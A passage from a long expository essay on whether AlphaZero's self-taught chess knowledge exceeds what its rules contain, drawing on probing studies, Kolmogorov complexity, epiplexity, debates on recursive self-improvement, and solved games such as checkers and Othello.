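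Marcus's other point, about how far the result extends, is harder to answer. AlphaZero's one design produced three separate programs, each tied to its own game. According to Marcus, the chess copy could not have played Go, and the Go copy might have needed retraining from scratch for a board of another size or a game where the aim was to lose. People can adapt to such changes in minutes. He thought the success in chess, shogi and Go made it likely that the same machinery would work for other two-player competitive games with no chance or hidden information, but gave much less reason to expect it to work elsewhere. DeepMind went only slightly further in *AlphaZero*, its announcement of the 2018 results, which referred to "potentially any perfect information game". Its later program MuZero did drop one of the built-in items on Marcus's list, since it planned its moves without a supplied copy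 of the rules.

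## Chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network

If the axiom-ceiling argument is right about concepts, AlphaZero's network should contain nothing that corresponds to king safety. The network is a huge collection of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can check this just by looking at it. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes, small models trained to detect a named concept in a network's internal activity. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

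### How a probe works

The team first turned each concept into a function *c* that takes a position and returns a number. "Having the bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. The team used Stockfish 8's scoring code for king safety, mobility, threats and similar concepts, and wrote another 116 functions themselves for concepts such as forks and pins.

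AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each of which turns the position into 16,384 numbers called activations. McGrath and colleagues ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network for each concept. The probe at a given layer is a weighted sum of that layer's activations *z*:

*g*(*z*) = **w** · *z* + *b*

Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* to bring *g*(*z*) as close as possible to *c*, without changing AlphaZero's own parameters. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activity. The team then scored each probe on positions it had not seen. A score of 1 means the probe reproduces the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

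The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute king safety directly from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then not be evidence about AlphaZero. For comparison, the team also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random parameters. When a probe does better on the trained network than on both of these, the improvement must come from something AlphaZero learned.

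### Which concepts appeared, and when

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every concept and layer at many points in a training run of one million steps. Many concepts scored low until about step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically climbed over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that from step 64,000 the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation scored above 0.75 at the tenth layer.

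The team also asked which concepts best predicted the network's value output. Material, the total worth of each side's pieces, mattered from about training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter after step 8,000 and became important only from about step 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn from books.

Kramnik came to similar conclusions by studying matches between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material in complicated positions and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. That version won only one of 100 games against the version from step 64,000, and Kramnik thought the main difference was in how well they handled king safety.

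Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never showed up clearly. Others, such as Stockfish's score for threats, were readable in the early layers of a well-trained network but much less so in the later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may weigh threats differently from Stockfish.

The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation made some of its worst errors in 12 positions that it rated too favourably for White. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to look ahead a little. Later work supports this explanation. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Jenner and colleagues found a learned look-ahead computation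 in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

A high score doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concept, or even that the probe has found the concept itself, because the probe may have picked up something that usually accompanies king safety. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out, since changing one concept in a real position usually changes several others. But the prediction was that the network would contain nothing corresponding to king safety, so even a close substitute is evidence against it.

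Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, give a reason not to overstate the resemblance to human thinking. They probed a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its early layers encoded concepts like control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They also note that its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. This network is only indirect evidence about AlphaZero because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations and not from self-play, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) points out.

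### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's opening moves developed in nearly the opposite way to human openings, which suggests that the rules don't lead every learner along the same path. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy. The untrained network gave all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits on average, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

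In recorded human games from before 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play. Human players gradually found alternatives to one favourite first move, while AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves and dropped most of them. The two records are not quite comparable, because AlphaZero's includes its play as a beginner and comes from training games with added randomness, whereas the human one comes mostly from fairly strong players.

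Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main third moves: a small pawn move, and a knight move known as the Berlin defence. Human experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik made it popular. Of four runs that differed only in their random starting point, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. Experts now consider the moves about equally good, so the rules may give a learner little reason to prefer either.

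### Looking for concepts that people lack

The concepts in these experiments were all human ones, so a defender of the argument could concede that AlphaZero rediscovered them and still doubt that it found any others. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts absent from human games and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

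The researchers first checked whether the network represented positions from AlphaZero's games differently from positions in grandmaster games. They ran both sets through the network and counted how many independent directions were needed to describe the activations. In the last main layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The counts for the input positions were almost the same (728 and 730), so greater variety on the board does not explain the gap.

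To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a vector **v**, a direction in the network's activity, such that

**v** · *z*⁺ ≥ **v** · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ those along a rejected one. Many vectors meet this condition, so the method takes the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few activations. Such a vector marks something that the preferred plan has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids.

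Most of these vectors are useless, because they fit a single position or repeat a known idea. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fit the same vector and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" to imitate the finished version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
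- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from those in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best move without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

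| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. In one of the first-round puzzles, a grandmaster brought a bishop out to a natural central square. AlphaZero first puts it on a more aggressive square, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly minor pawn move weakens the black king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

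The study is very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Given how much the results vary between concepts, it should be at least 0.3, which would put the gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of about seven.

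A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, while the AI student had a comparison group trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues admit this is possible but think it less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas. A grandmaster could also find the right move for the wrong reason. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people see a new position and predict whether the machine's concept applies to it.

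Go offers broader evidence that people can learn from these programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play improved after superhuman programs appeared, as players broke with traditional strategies. But AlphaGo, the program that started this change, had learned from human games.

### New concepts or new combinations?

It is unclear whether the grandmasters learned a new concept. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break with human principles, and they count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as "superhuman knowledge". They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. Their novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, so it may let through ideas that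 grandmasters know but seldom get to play.

A direction in a network's activity need not be a concept in the ordinary sense. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about language models, where some features that researchers find don't clearly match what philosophers mean by a concept. Newer work on chess tries to identify what such features represent. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) checks its interpretations with rule-based tests and has three human players rate how consistent and how complex the features are. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a network design now used in Leela, reports features that match forks, pins and lesser-known patterns.

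All these concepts combine what the program was given, as did the odd integers that STABB defined, and a defender of the argument might say that they are therefore not new. But every concept a human player has about a position is also a combination of this kind. King safety, for example, combines the positions of the king, its pawns and the enemy pieces. If combinations don't count as new concepts, then nobody has had a new idea about how to judge a chess position since the rules were settled.

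McGrath and colleagues discuss a mathematical form of the same objection. By the data processing inequality theorem, no calculation on a position can add information about it, so the network's later layers cannot contain more information about the position than its input does. But the calculation can make that information easier to use. An encrypted picture, for example, contains as much information as the original but is useless to someone without the key. The probe scores measure how much an observer limited to weighted sums can find out, and that amount rose during training even though the total information could not.

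### What if the architecture contained every concept?

A defender of the argument that a machine cannot exceed its axioms can also reply that AlphaZero's concepts were limited from the start, because DeepMind fixed the number of layers and parameters before training began. Every concept AlphaZero could form corresponds to some setting of those parameters, and training only selected one setting.

This is correct, but it leaves the argument with almost no content. If a machine has every concept that its network could represent, then AlphaZero already had king safety when it was moving at random, along with every mistaken theory of king safety that the same number of parameters could represent. The hard part was picking out a good one, which AlphaZero did using the results of its own games. The reply also makes the limit depend on the learner instead of the axioms. The rules of chess don't require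 a network to have 20 layers, and a larger network trained on the same rules could represent more.

A fixed architecture limits which concepts a network can form. Each of AlphaZero's pattern detectors covers only a three-by-three block of squares, so information about a distant bishop needs several layers to cross the board. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues show a feature for diagonal moves that reaches at most three squares in the first layer and further in later ones. A concept that takes more steps to compute than the network has layers can't form in a single pass, no matter how simple the rules are or how long training lasts. Even a concept that would fit may never form if self-play provides too little guidance towards it, as happens in the game of Nim.

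## The dispute over where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

The file that holds AlphaZero's trained chess network is much larger than any statement of the rules of chess. AlphaZero was given no human games or advice, which raises the question of where the file's contents came from. According to a mathematical form of the axiom-ceiling argument, the file contains hardly any information beyond the program that produced it. This is correct on one standard definition of information, but the dispute is about whether it limits how good a program can become.

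### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of bits *x* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and others introduced the definition in the 1960s. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in 2^*c* has a program that is *c* or more bits shorter than the string, so the chance of saving even 20 bits is less than one in a million.

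The exact figure depends on the programming language, but it varies by at most a constant, since a program in one language can run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it. The definition also sets no limit on running time, so a program that takes a second and one that takes longer than the age of the universe count the same if they have the same length.

It is easy to see why a closed program can't produce much complexity. Suppose a program *p* takes no input and prints *y*. Then *p* is itself a program that prints *y*, so *K*(*y*) is at most the length of *p*. More generally, if a deterministic procedure *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

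*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

because we can take the shortest program for *x*, add the shortest program for *f*, and spend a fixed number of bits *c* on feeding the result of one into the other.

If a program runs without stopping, its memory can become slightly more complex than the program itself, because describing the memory after *t* steps takes the program plus the number *t*, which adds about log₂ *t* bits. A program that counts upwards for ever will eventually hold every possible string, including very complex ones, but it needs roughly 2^*n* steps to reach a typical string of *n* bits. After 10^20 steps, *t* still adds only about 67 bits. Random numbers from a physical source would add more, but they count as input, so a program that uses them is no longer closed.

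### Ten pounds of axioms and a twenty-pound theorem

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician at IBM, wanted a way to weigh axioms and theorems, so that ten pounds of axioms could never yield a twenty-pound theorem (*Gödel's Theorem and Information*, 1982). In this form, the axiom-ceiling argument resembles a conservation law.

Chaitin's theorem is narrower. He treats a formal system as a program that lists its theorems, and takes the program's length in bits, *N*, as the system's size. Such a system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than *N* plus a constant, although all but finitely many strings do. Suppose a system far smaller than a billion bits could prove that some string has a complexity above a billion. Then a short program could go through the system's proofs in order of length, stop at the first such proof, and print the string. That program would need far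 fewer than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be far below a billion, and the system would have proved something false.

In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen (1998) thinks the image of pounds rests on a confusion. The weight of the axioms is the complexity of a text, while the weight of the theorem is the complexity that the theorem attributes to something else. He compares this to mixing up Boston, which has some 800,000 people, with "Boston", which has six letters. If we weigh both sides as texts, the claim that a theorem cannot weigh more than its axioms is false. The single axiom that everything equals itself implies *n* = *n* for every number *n*, including numbers with a trillion random digits. A long list of such equations, taken as axioms, would weigh far more than that single axiom but prove less.

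Raatikainen also rejects the view that the limit in Chaitin's theorem measures a theory's strength. The limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs, particularly on the first program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove that it does. With a contrived numbering, he gets a limit of zero for every sound theory from a very weak arithmetic up to standard set theory. He admits that this numbering is bizarre but denies that any one numbering is the natural one, and he has other examples that don't depend on the bizarre numbering. The dispute may not be settled, since Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a new way to vindicate Chaitin's claims using later refinements of the theorem.

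Whoever is right, a chess program doesn't have to prove that strings are complex. Chaitin also didn't use his theorem to argue against machine intelligence. In the same paper, he thanks his colleagues John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz for making him realize that Gödel's theorem is no obstacle to a practical AI system based on formal logic.

### The bits in AlphaZero

The inequality for *K* applies to AlphaZero directly. Let *W* be the trained weights, the parameters that the network has at the end of training. One way to describe *W* is to give the program that produced it and say when to stop:

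*K*(*W*) ≤ rules + training code + random seed + log₂(number of games) + *c*

The training code includes the search, the design of the network and all the settings. The seed is a short number from which the program generates the "random" starting parameters and exploration noise. Silver and colleagues trained the chess version on 44 million games, and writing down a number of that size takes 26 bits.

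For comparison, we can estimate the size of the stored weights. Each of the network's main pattern detectors covers nine squares in each of 256 grids, so it has 2,304 weights. With 256 detectors in each of 38 layers, that makes about 22 million weights, or about 717 million bits at 32 bits each. The sizes of the code and the seed in this table are guesses.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rules and training code (one megabyte) | 8,000,000 |
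| Random seed | 256 |
| Number of games | 26 |
| Upper limit on *K*(*W*), roughly | 8,000,000 |
| Weights as stored | 717,000,000 |

So the weights have at most about a ninetieth of the complexity that their size suggests. A network with ten times as many parameters would have nearly the same limit on its complexity, because only the few characters of code that set the network's size would change. Someone who already had the code and the seed would need 26 more bits of information to reproduce the trained network, but would also need a great many computers to run the training.

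DeepMind's run was probably not exactly repeatable. Thousands of chips were generating games at once, and small differences in timing could have changed which games the network saw first. A full description of *W* would have to record those differences, which might take many millions of bits and make *K*(*W*) much larger. But this extra complexity would be noise, and there's no reason to think that a repeatable run would produce a weaker player.

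Perfect play is an even stronger case against using complexity to measure skill. A program that works backwards from the end of the game needs only the rules and a few more lines of code, with no network. It is almost certainly shorter than AlphaZero's training program and would play without mistakes if it had unlimited time, but in practice it would never finish computing its first move. A player that follows a giant table of randomly chosen moves, by contrast, is enormously complex and plays terribly.

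### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, addressed the general argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), nine years before AlphaZero. He accepts that a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity without a source of true randomness. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner of a competition among them. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's. By the same reasoning, the whole universe might have a complexity of about 500 bits if its laws are short enough. A single planet would have far more, since you would also have to say where to find it.

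Yudkowsky denies that a system needs more complexity to become more capable. The best argument that it does comes from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in general. If a solver is correct for all programs up to some size, that size can't exceed the solver's complexity by more than a small constant. So it may seem that a machine has to take in complexity from outside to solve larger problems.

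Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur. The theorem sets an upper limit on what a solver of a given complexity can do, but it doesn't imply that a solver gets near that limit or that raising the limit makes the solver better. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a machine would also raise its complexity, without teaching it any mathematics.

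He goes further and argues that, in principle, sensory input doesn't help with mathematics. A closed system with unlimited memory could write out every sequence of experiences it might have, up to some length, together with its own reactions. If one of those experiences would have led it to a proof, it could find the proof without outside input. His most extravagant example is a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilization spanning galaxies. By definition that civilization has 400 bits of complexity, less than the person who wrote the program, yet it would be far better at mathematics.

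This refutes the claim that low complexity implies low ability. But Yudkowsky's examples assume unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, outside help can matter a great deal, because a hint or a finished proof reduces the search required. For example, DeepMind's network trained on human games played better than AlphaGo Zero for the first hours of AlphaGo Zero's training. Yudkowsky mentions such practical limits only in passing, conceding that a closed mind might be more limited "if it's just running on a laptop computer or something". AlphaZero is the example his essay lacked, a short program that became much more capable on existing hardware.

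### The exchange over Anton's argument

The argument came back on Twitter, where a user named Anton (@atroyn) directed it at recursive self-improvement, the idea that a program could write a better version of itself, which would write a better one still. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, quotes most of what Anton wrote. His reasoning runs like this:

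1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity itself.
3. To improve itself, a program would have to output a program more complex than it is.
4. No program can do that, so recursive self-improvement is impossible.

The post disputes the second step. A predictor is a rule that takes in observations and returns predictions, and a very good rule can be short. In theory, an ideal reasoner could start from a simple recipe for assigning probabilities to hypotheses and then update those probabilities correctly on whatever it observed. A worse reasoner makes particular mistakes on particular observations, and specifying them all may take a long program. One commenter on the post compares two programs that predict the path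 of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points and draws straight lines between them, while the other uses a parabola, which is simpler and more accurate.

Other commenters thought that Anton might have had a better argument in mind. If the first program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, no better predictor can be shorter, because any program that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser one. The first program then has little or no room to improve, since it can't write anything much more complex than itself. This version is valid, but few real programs are the shortest at their level. One reply pointed out that a first self-improving AI written by people is unlikely to be. AlphaZero clearly wasn't, because a shorter program plays chess perfectly.

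One comment on the post compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. The two have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the roughly four characters that give the number of games. But the second is better at Go in an obvious sense, if you want to play now rather than wait for the games to finish. At the speed of DeepMind's chess run, 10^20 games would take over two billion years.

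Nobody has trained AlphaZero on 10^20 games, and it might have stopped improving long before then. The finished chess version illustrates the same point. Training took it from random moves to beating Stockfish, and specifying the number of games takes 26 bits of the description. The trained network and the instructions for training it have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, but someone who has to choose a move within a minute needs the trained network, because carrying out the instructions takes nine hours on more than 5,000 chips.

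### Measuring information for a limited observer

This leaves the original question unanswered. If the network learned something that Kolmogorov complexity can't capture, we would like a measure that can. The computer scientist Samson Abramsky met this problem when a well-known physicist demanded to know how he could say that computation increases information, since Claude Shannon's theory of information rules this out. In Shannon's theory, a message carries information only if it could have been different, so the result of a fixed calculation carries none. In *Information, Processes and Games*, Abramsky (2016) suggests that computing makes the information we want explicit and discards the rest. He adds that what counts as a gain depends on the user. Going from 3 × 5 to 15 helps someone who needs the product, while the reverse helps someone who needs the factors. He presents these as preliminary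 remarks and leaves the full theory to future work.

In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure that depends on how much computation the observer can afford. Take a source of data *X* and consider all the programs *P* that can assign probabilities to its possible outputs within a time limit *T*. Describing the data with such a program costs

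|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions, which is small if the program usually gives a high probability to what happens. For the program with the lowest total, the first term is the data's **epiplexity**, the structure the observer can use, and the second is its **time-bounded entropy**, the part that still looks random.

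A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy of a million bits, because no program predicts them better than guessing. An endlessly alternating string has hardly any of either. Data with a lot of epiplexity has regularities worth the space it takes to write them down.

Both quantities can go up when a deterministic program runs. The clearest case for entropy is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a generator turns 256 bits into a million, the output still has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, but it looks like nearly a million random bits to an observer without the time to search for the seed. This works only because the generator is easy to run forwards and hard to run backwards. Finzi and colleagues show that a computation can't add much to the total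 when a short, fast program can also reverse it.

Epiplexity can increase for a similar reason. An observer who doesn't have time to follow a process step by step may do better with a collection of shortcuts, and these can take more space to write down than the process itself. Chess players, for example, need ideas like king safety because they don't have the unlimited time it would take to play from the rules alone.

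### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

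They compared three rules that are equally short and equally cheap to run:

- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or entropy.
- With rule 30 the models made no progress at all. To them its output was pure noise, with maximal entropy and no epiplexity.
- With rule 54 the models kept improving slowly as they received more computation. The data had a moderate amount of entropy and a high epiplexity.

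We can't tell from the length of a short rule whether it will give a learner a lot to discover or nothing it can use.

A second experiment with rule 54 is closer to the question about AlphaZero. One kind of model had to predict the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. With small computing budgets the direct models did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because they were learning more of the moving patterns the rule produces and how these collide. Above a certain budget the step-by-step models abruptly became better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. They had apparently learned the short rule itself and now had enough computation to apply it 48 times, so they no longer needed the stored knowledge that had substituted for computation at smaller budgets.

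### How far this explains AlphaZero

Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero several times as a reason to want a new measure, epiplexity. They write that saying AlphaZero learned little or no information is "clearly missing the mark", but they never apply the measure to it. Their chess experiments use human games from the website Lichess, and test whether a model learns more when it sees the final position before the moves that led to it. The model did learn more in that order, and it was better at judging positions. Applying epiplexity to AlphaZero would also raise a problem, because the measure is defined for a fixed source of data, and AlphaZero's data changed as it learned.

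The mathematical support is uneven too. The main theorems assume that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Most cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. Even with it, the theorem about structure shows only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data, which Finzi and colleagues call a very modest amount. They think it likely that computation can create epiplexity without limit, but they have not proved it. They estimate epiplexity roughly from how much a model improves during training and for how long. Their two methods can give estimates that differ by a factor of several, though they mostly rank data in the same order.

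Epiplexity also doesn't measure skill, since a network could absorb a lot of structure that has nothing to do with winning. The idea still seems the best available account of what the 717 million stored bits are for. They hold shortcuts that only a player with limited time would find useful. McGrath and colleagues' probes found king safety in the trained network but not in the untrained one. This is more direct evidence that AlphaZero has such shortcuts, but the probes didn't measure how many bits the shortcuts take up.

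### Deduction or guesswork?

In Dietterich's classification, AlphaZero as a whole gained only speed from its training, as LEX did. It has no inputs if its random seed is fixed, and the set of statements that follow logically from the rules of chess is the same after 44 million games as before the first.

The network on its own has to evaluate positions it has never seen, after training on positions paired with the results of searches and games. These examples don't entail its new evaluations, which are therefore what Dietterich called unjustified inductive leaps, and some of them are wrong. If the network rates a lost position as winning, that evaluation cannot be deduced from the rules, which imply the opposite. The rules, the code and the random seed together do imply that the network will produce this mistaken number.

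This exposes an ambiguity in premise 2 of the axiom-ceiling argument, that everything a closed system derives lies in the closure of its axioms. The premise holds for facts about what AlphaZero will compute but fails for some of its judgments about chess, because the program guesses as well as deduces. A defender could correctly answer that no single false belief is an improvement, but AlphaZero's true judgments come from the same guesswork, and deducing them would take far too much computation in most positions. AlphaZero also differs from Dietterich's imaginary program that believes random sentences, because it acts on its judgments in games and the rules determine who wins.

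### What the rules leave open

The commenter who compared the two AlphaZeros also said that part of Anton's argument is right, because some facts have to come from observation. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, you can't work out how it landed, and neither could a more intelligent successor that you built.

The theorem about complexity does apply here. A closed program of 1,000 bits can't print the record of a million coin tosses, except for fewer than one in every 2^999,000 possible records. It could print a list of every possible record, just as Yudkowsky's closed system could write out every possible experience, but it couldn't identify which one had happened.

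Even in chess, the rules don't determine some useful facts, such as which openings a particular grandmaster has neglected or how Stockfish divides its time. A player who knew these facts could set traps that would make no sense against anyone else, but AlphaZero could not have learned such facts by playing itself. It could do without them because perfect play secures at least the value of the position against every opponent.

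## What good play costs to compute: solved games, Hex and chess

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody has worked out the answer. Researchers have answered the same question for checkers and Othello, and their work quantifies the gap between what a game's rules imply and what a computer can find out.

| Game | Possible positions | Solved? | Positions searched or stored |
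|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Yes, from the start (2007): a draw | about 10^14 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Yes, from the start (2023): a draw | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Only with seven or fewer pieces left | 4 × 10^14 |
| Go | 2 × 10^170 | No | |

The figure for Go comes from the 361 points on the board. Each can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. In 2016 the computer scientist John Tromp calculated the exact number of legal arrangements, which is about 1% of the total.

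A game can be solved to different degrees. A weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position and a strategy that guarantees it against every reply. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise. The least demanding kind gives only the result, without a strategy, and Hex is the standard example.

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to link two opposite sides. The first player can always force a win. Hex can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then put a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second. If it ever called for the hexagon that already held the extra stone, the first player could play anywhere else, since an extra stone never does any harm in Hex. Both players would then have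 a winning strategy, which is impossible. This proof covers boards of every size, but it doesn't show the first player which moves to make. Demaine and Hearn note in a survey of the complexity of games that nobody has found an efficient general description of the winning strategy.

### Checkers

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a weak solution of checkers after 18 years of work, with a break of about five years. They worked forward from the start of the game and backward from its end.

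The team built databases of endgames by working backwards. A position with one piece is a win for the side that has it. Every two-piece position leads to a one-piece position or a repetition, so its value follows from results already in the database. Positions with three or more pieces are solved the same way. By 2005 the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes. The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time, but only a month when the team did it again in 2001 on much faster computers.

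Working forwards, they searched from the starting position until every line they needed reached a position in the databases. Such a search can skip most of the game's positions. A proof that Black can avoid losing needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, but it has to cover every reply by White, so only half of the turns branch. With *b* legal moves per turn and *d* turns, a full search examines about *b*^*d* positions, while alpha-beta search can in the best case examine about *b*^(*d*/2).

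The forward search took about 10^14 steps. Together, the search and the databases covered roughly one in every four million positions. The result confirmed what grandmasters had thought for decades, that checkers is a draw.

The stored proof also omits whatever isn't needed to establish the result, so it may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. A strong solution would have to store all 5 × 10^20 positions, which Schaeffer and colleagues thought would take about 10^18 bytes even with excellent compression.

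Their program Chinook was much stronger than any human by 1996, 11 years before the proof was complete. But there was little room to improve on the best human play in checkers. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. A perfect program would have drawn most of its games with him and could have shown its superiority mainly by never making the rare oversight.

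### Othello

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a supercomputer owned by the Japanese company Preferred Networks to prove that Othello is also a draw. He first listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, counting mirror images as the same position, and used the Othello program Edax to estimate the result of each, running it for at least ten seconds per position. He then picked 2,587 of these positions whose estimated results, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw. To prove those estimates, he searched 1.5 billion later positions that had 36 empty squares, following each to the end of the game.

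Edax's estimates can be wrong, but the proof doesn't rely on them because they only determined what to try first. This shows how fallible judgment can reduce the computation needed to find a truth without adding to the axioms.

The search covered 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or about one in every seven billion in the game. At the speed Takizawa reports for Edax, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed around 1,300 years. Much of the computing time went to positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. A strong player would hardly have looked at them, but the search had to prove the result, so it couldn't skip a position just because it looked won.

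Takizawa describes the result as barely meeting the standard for a weak solution. His program looks up its early moves in a table and then relies on Edax, which needs a great deal of computation in some positions. The program never loses, but it isn't guaranteed to take advantage of an opponent's blunder. Takizawa's later paper, *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024), defines an intermediate goal, which is to find the exact value of every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything. He has reached this goal for a six-by-six board but not for the full board.

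### Chess endgames

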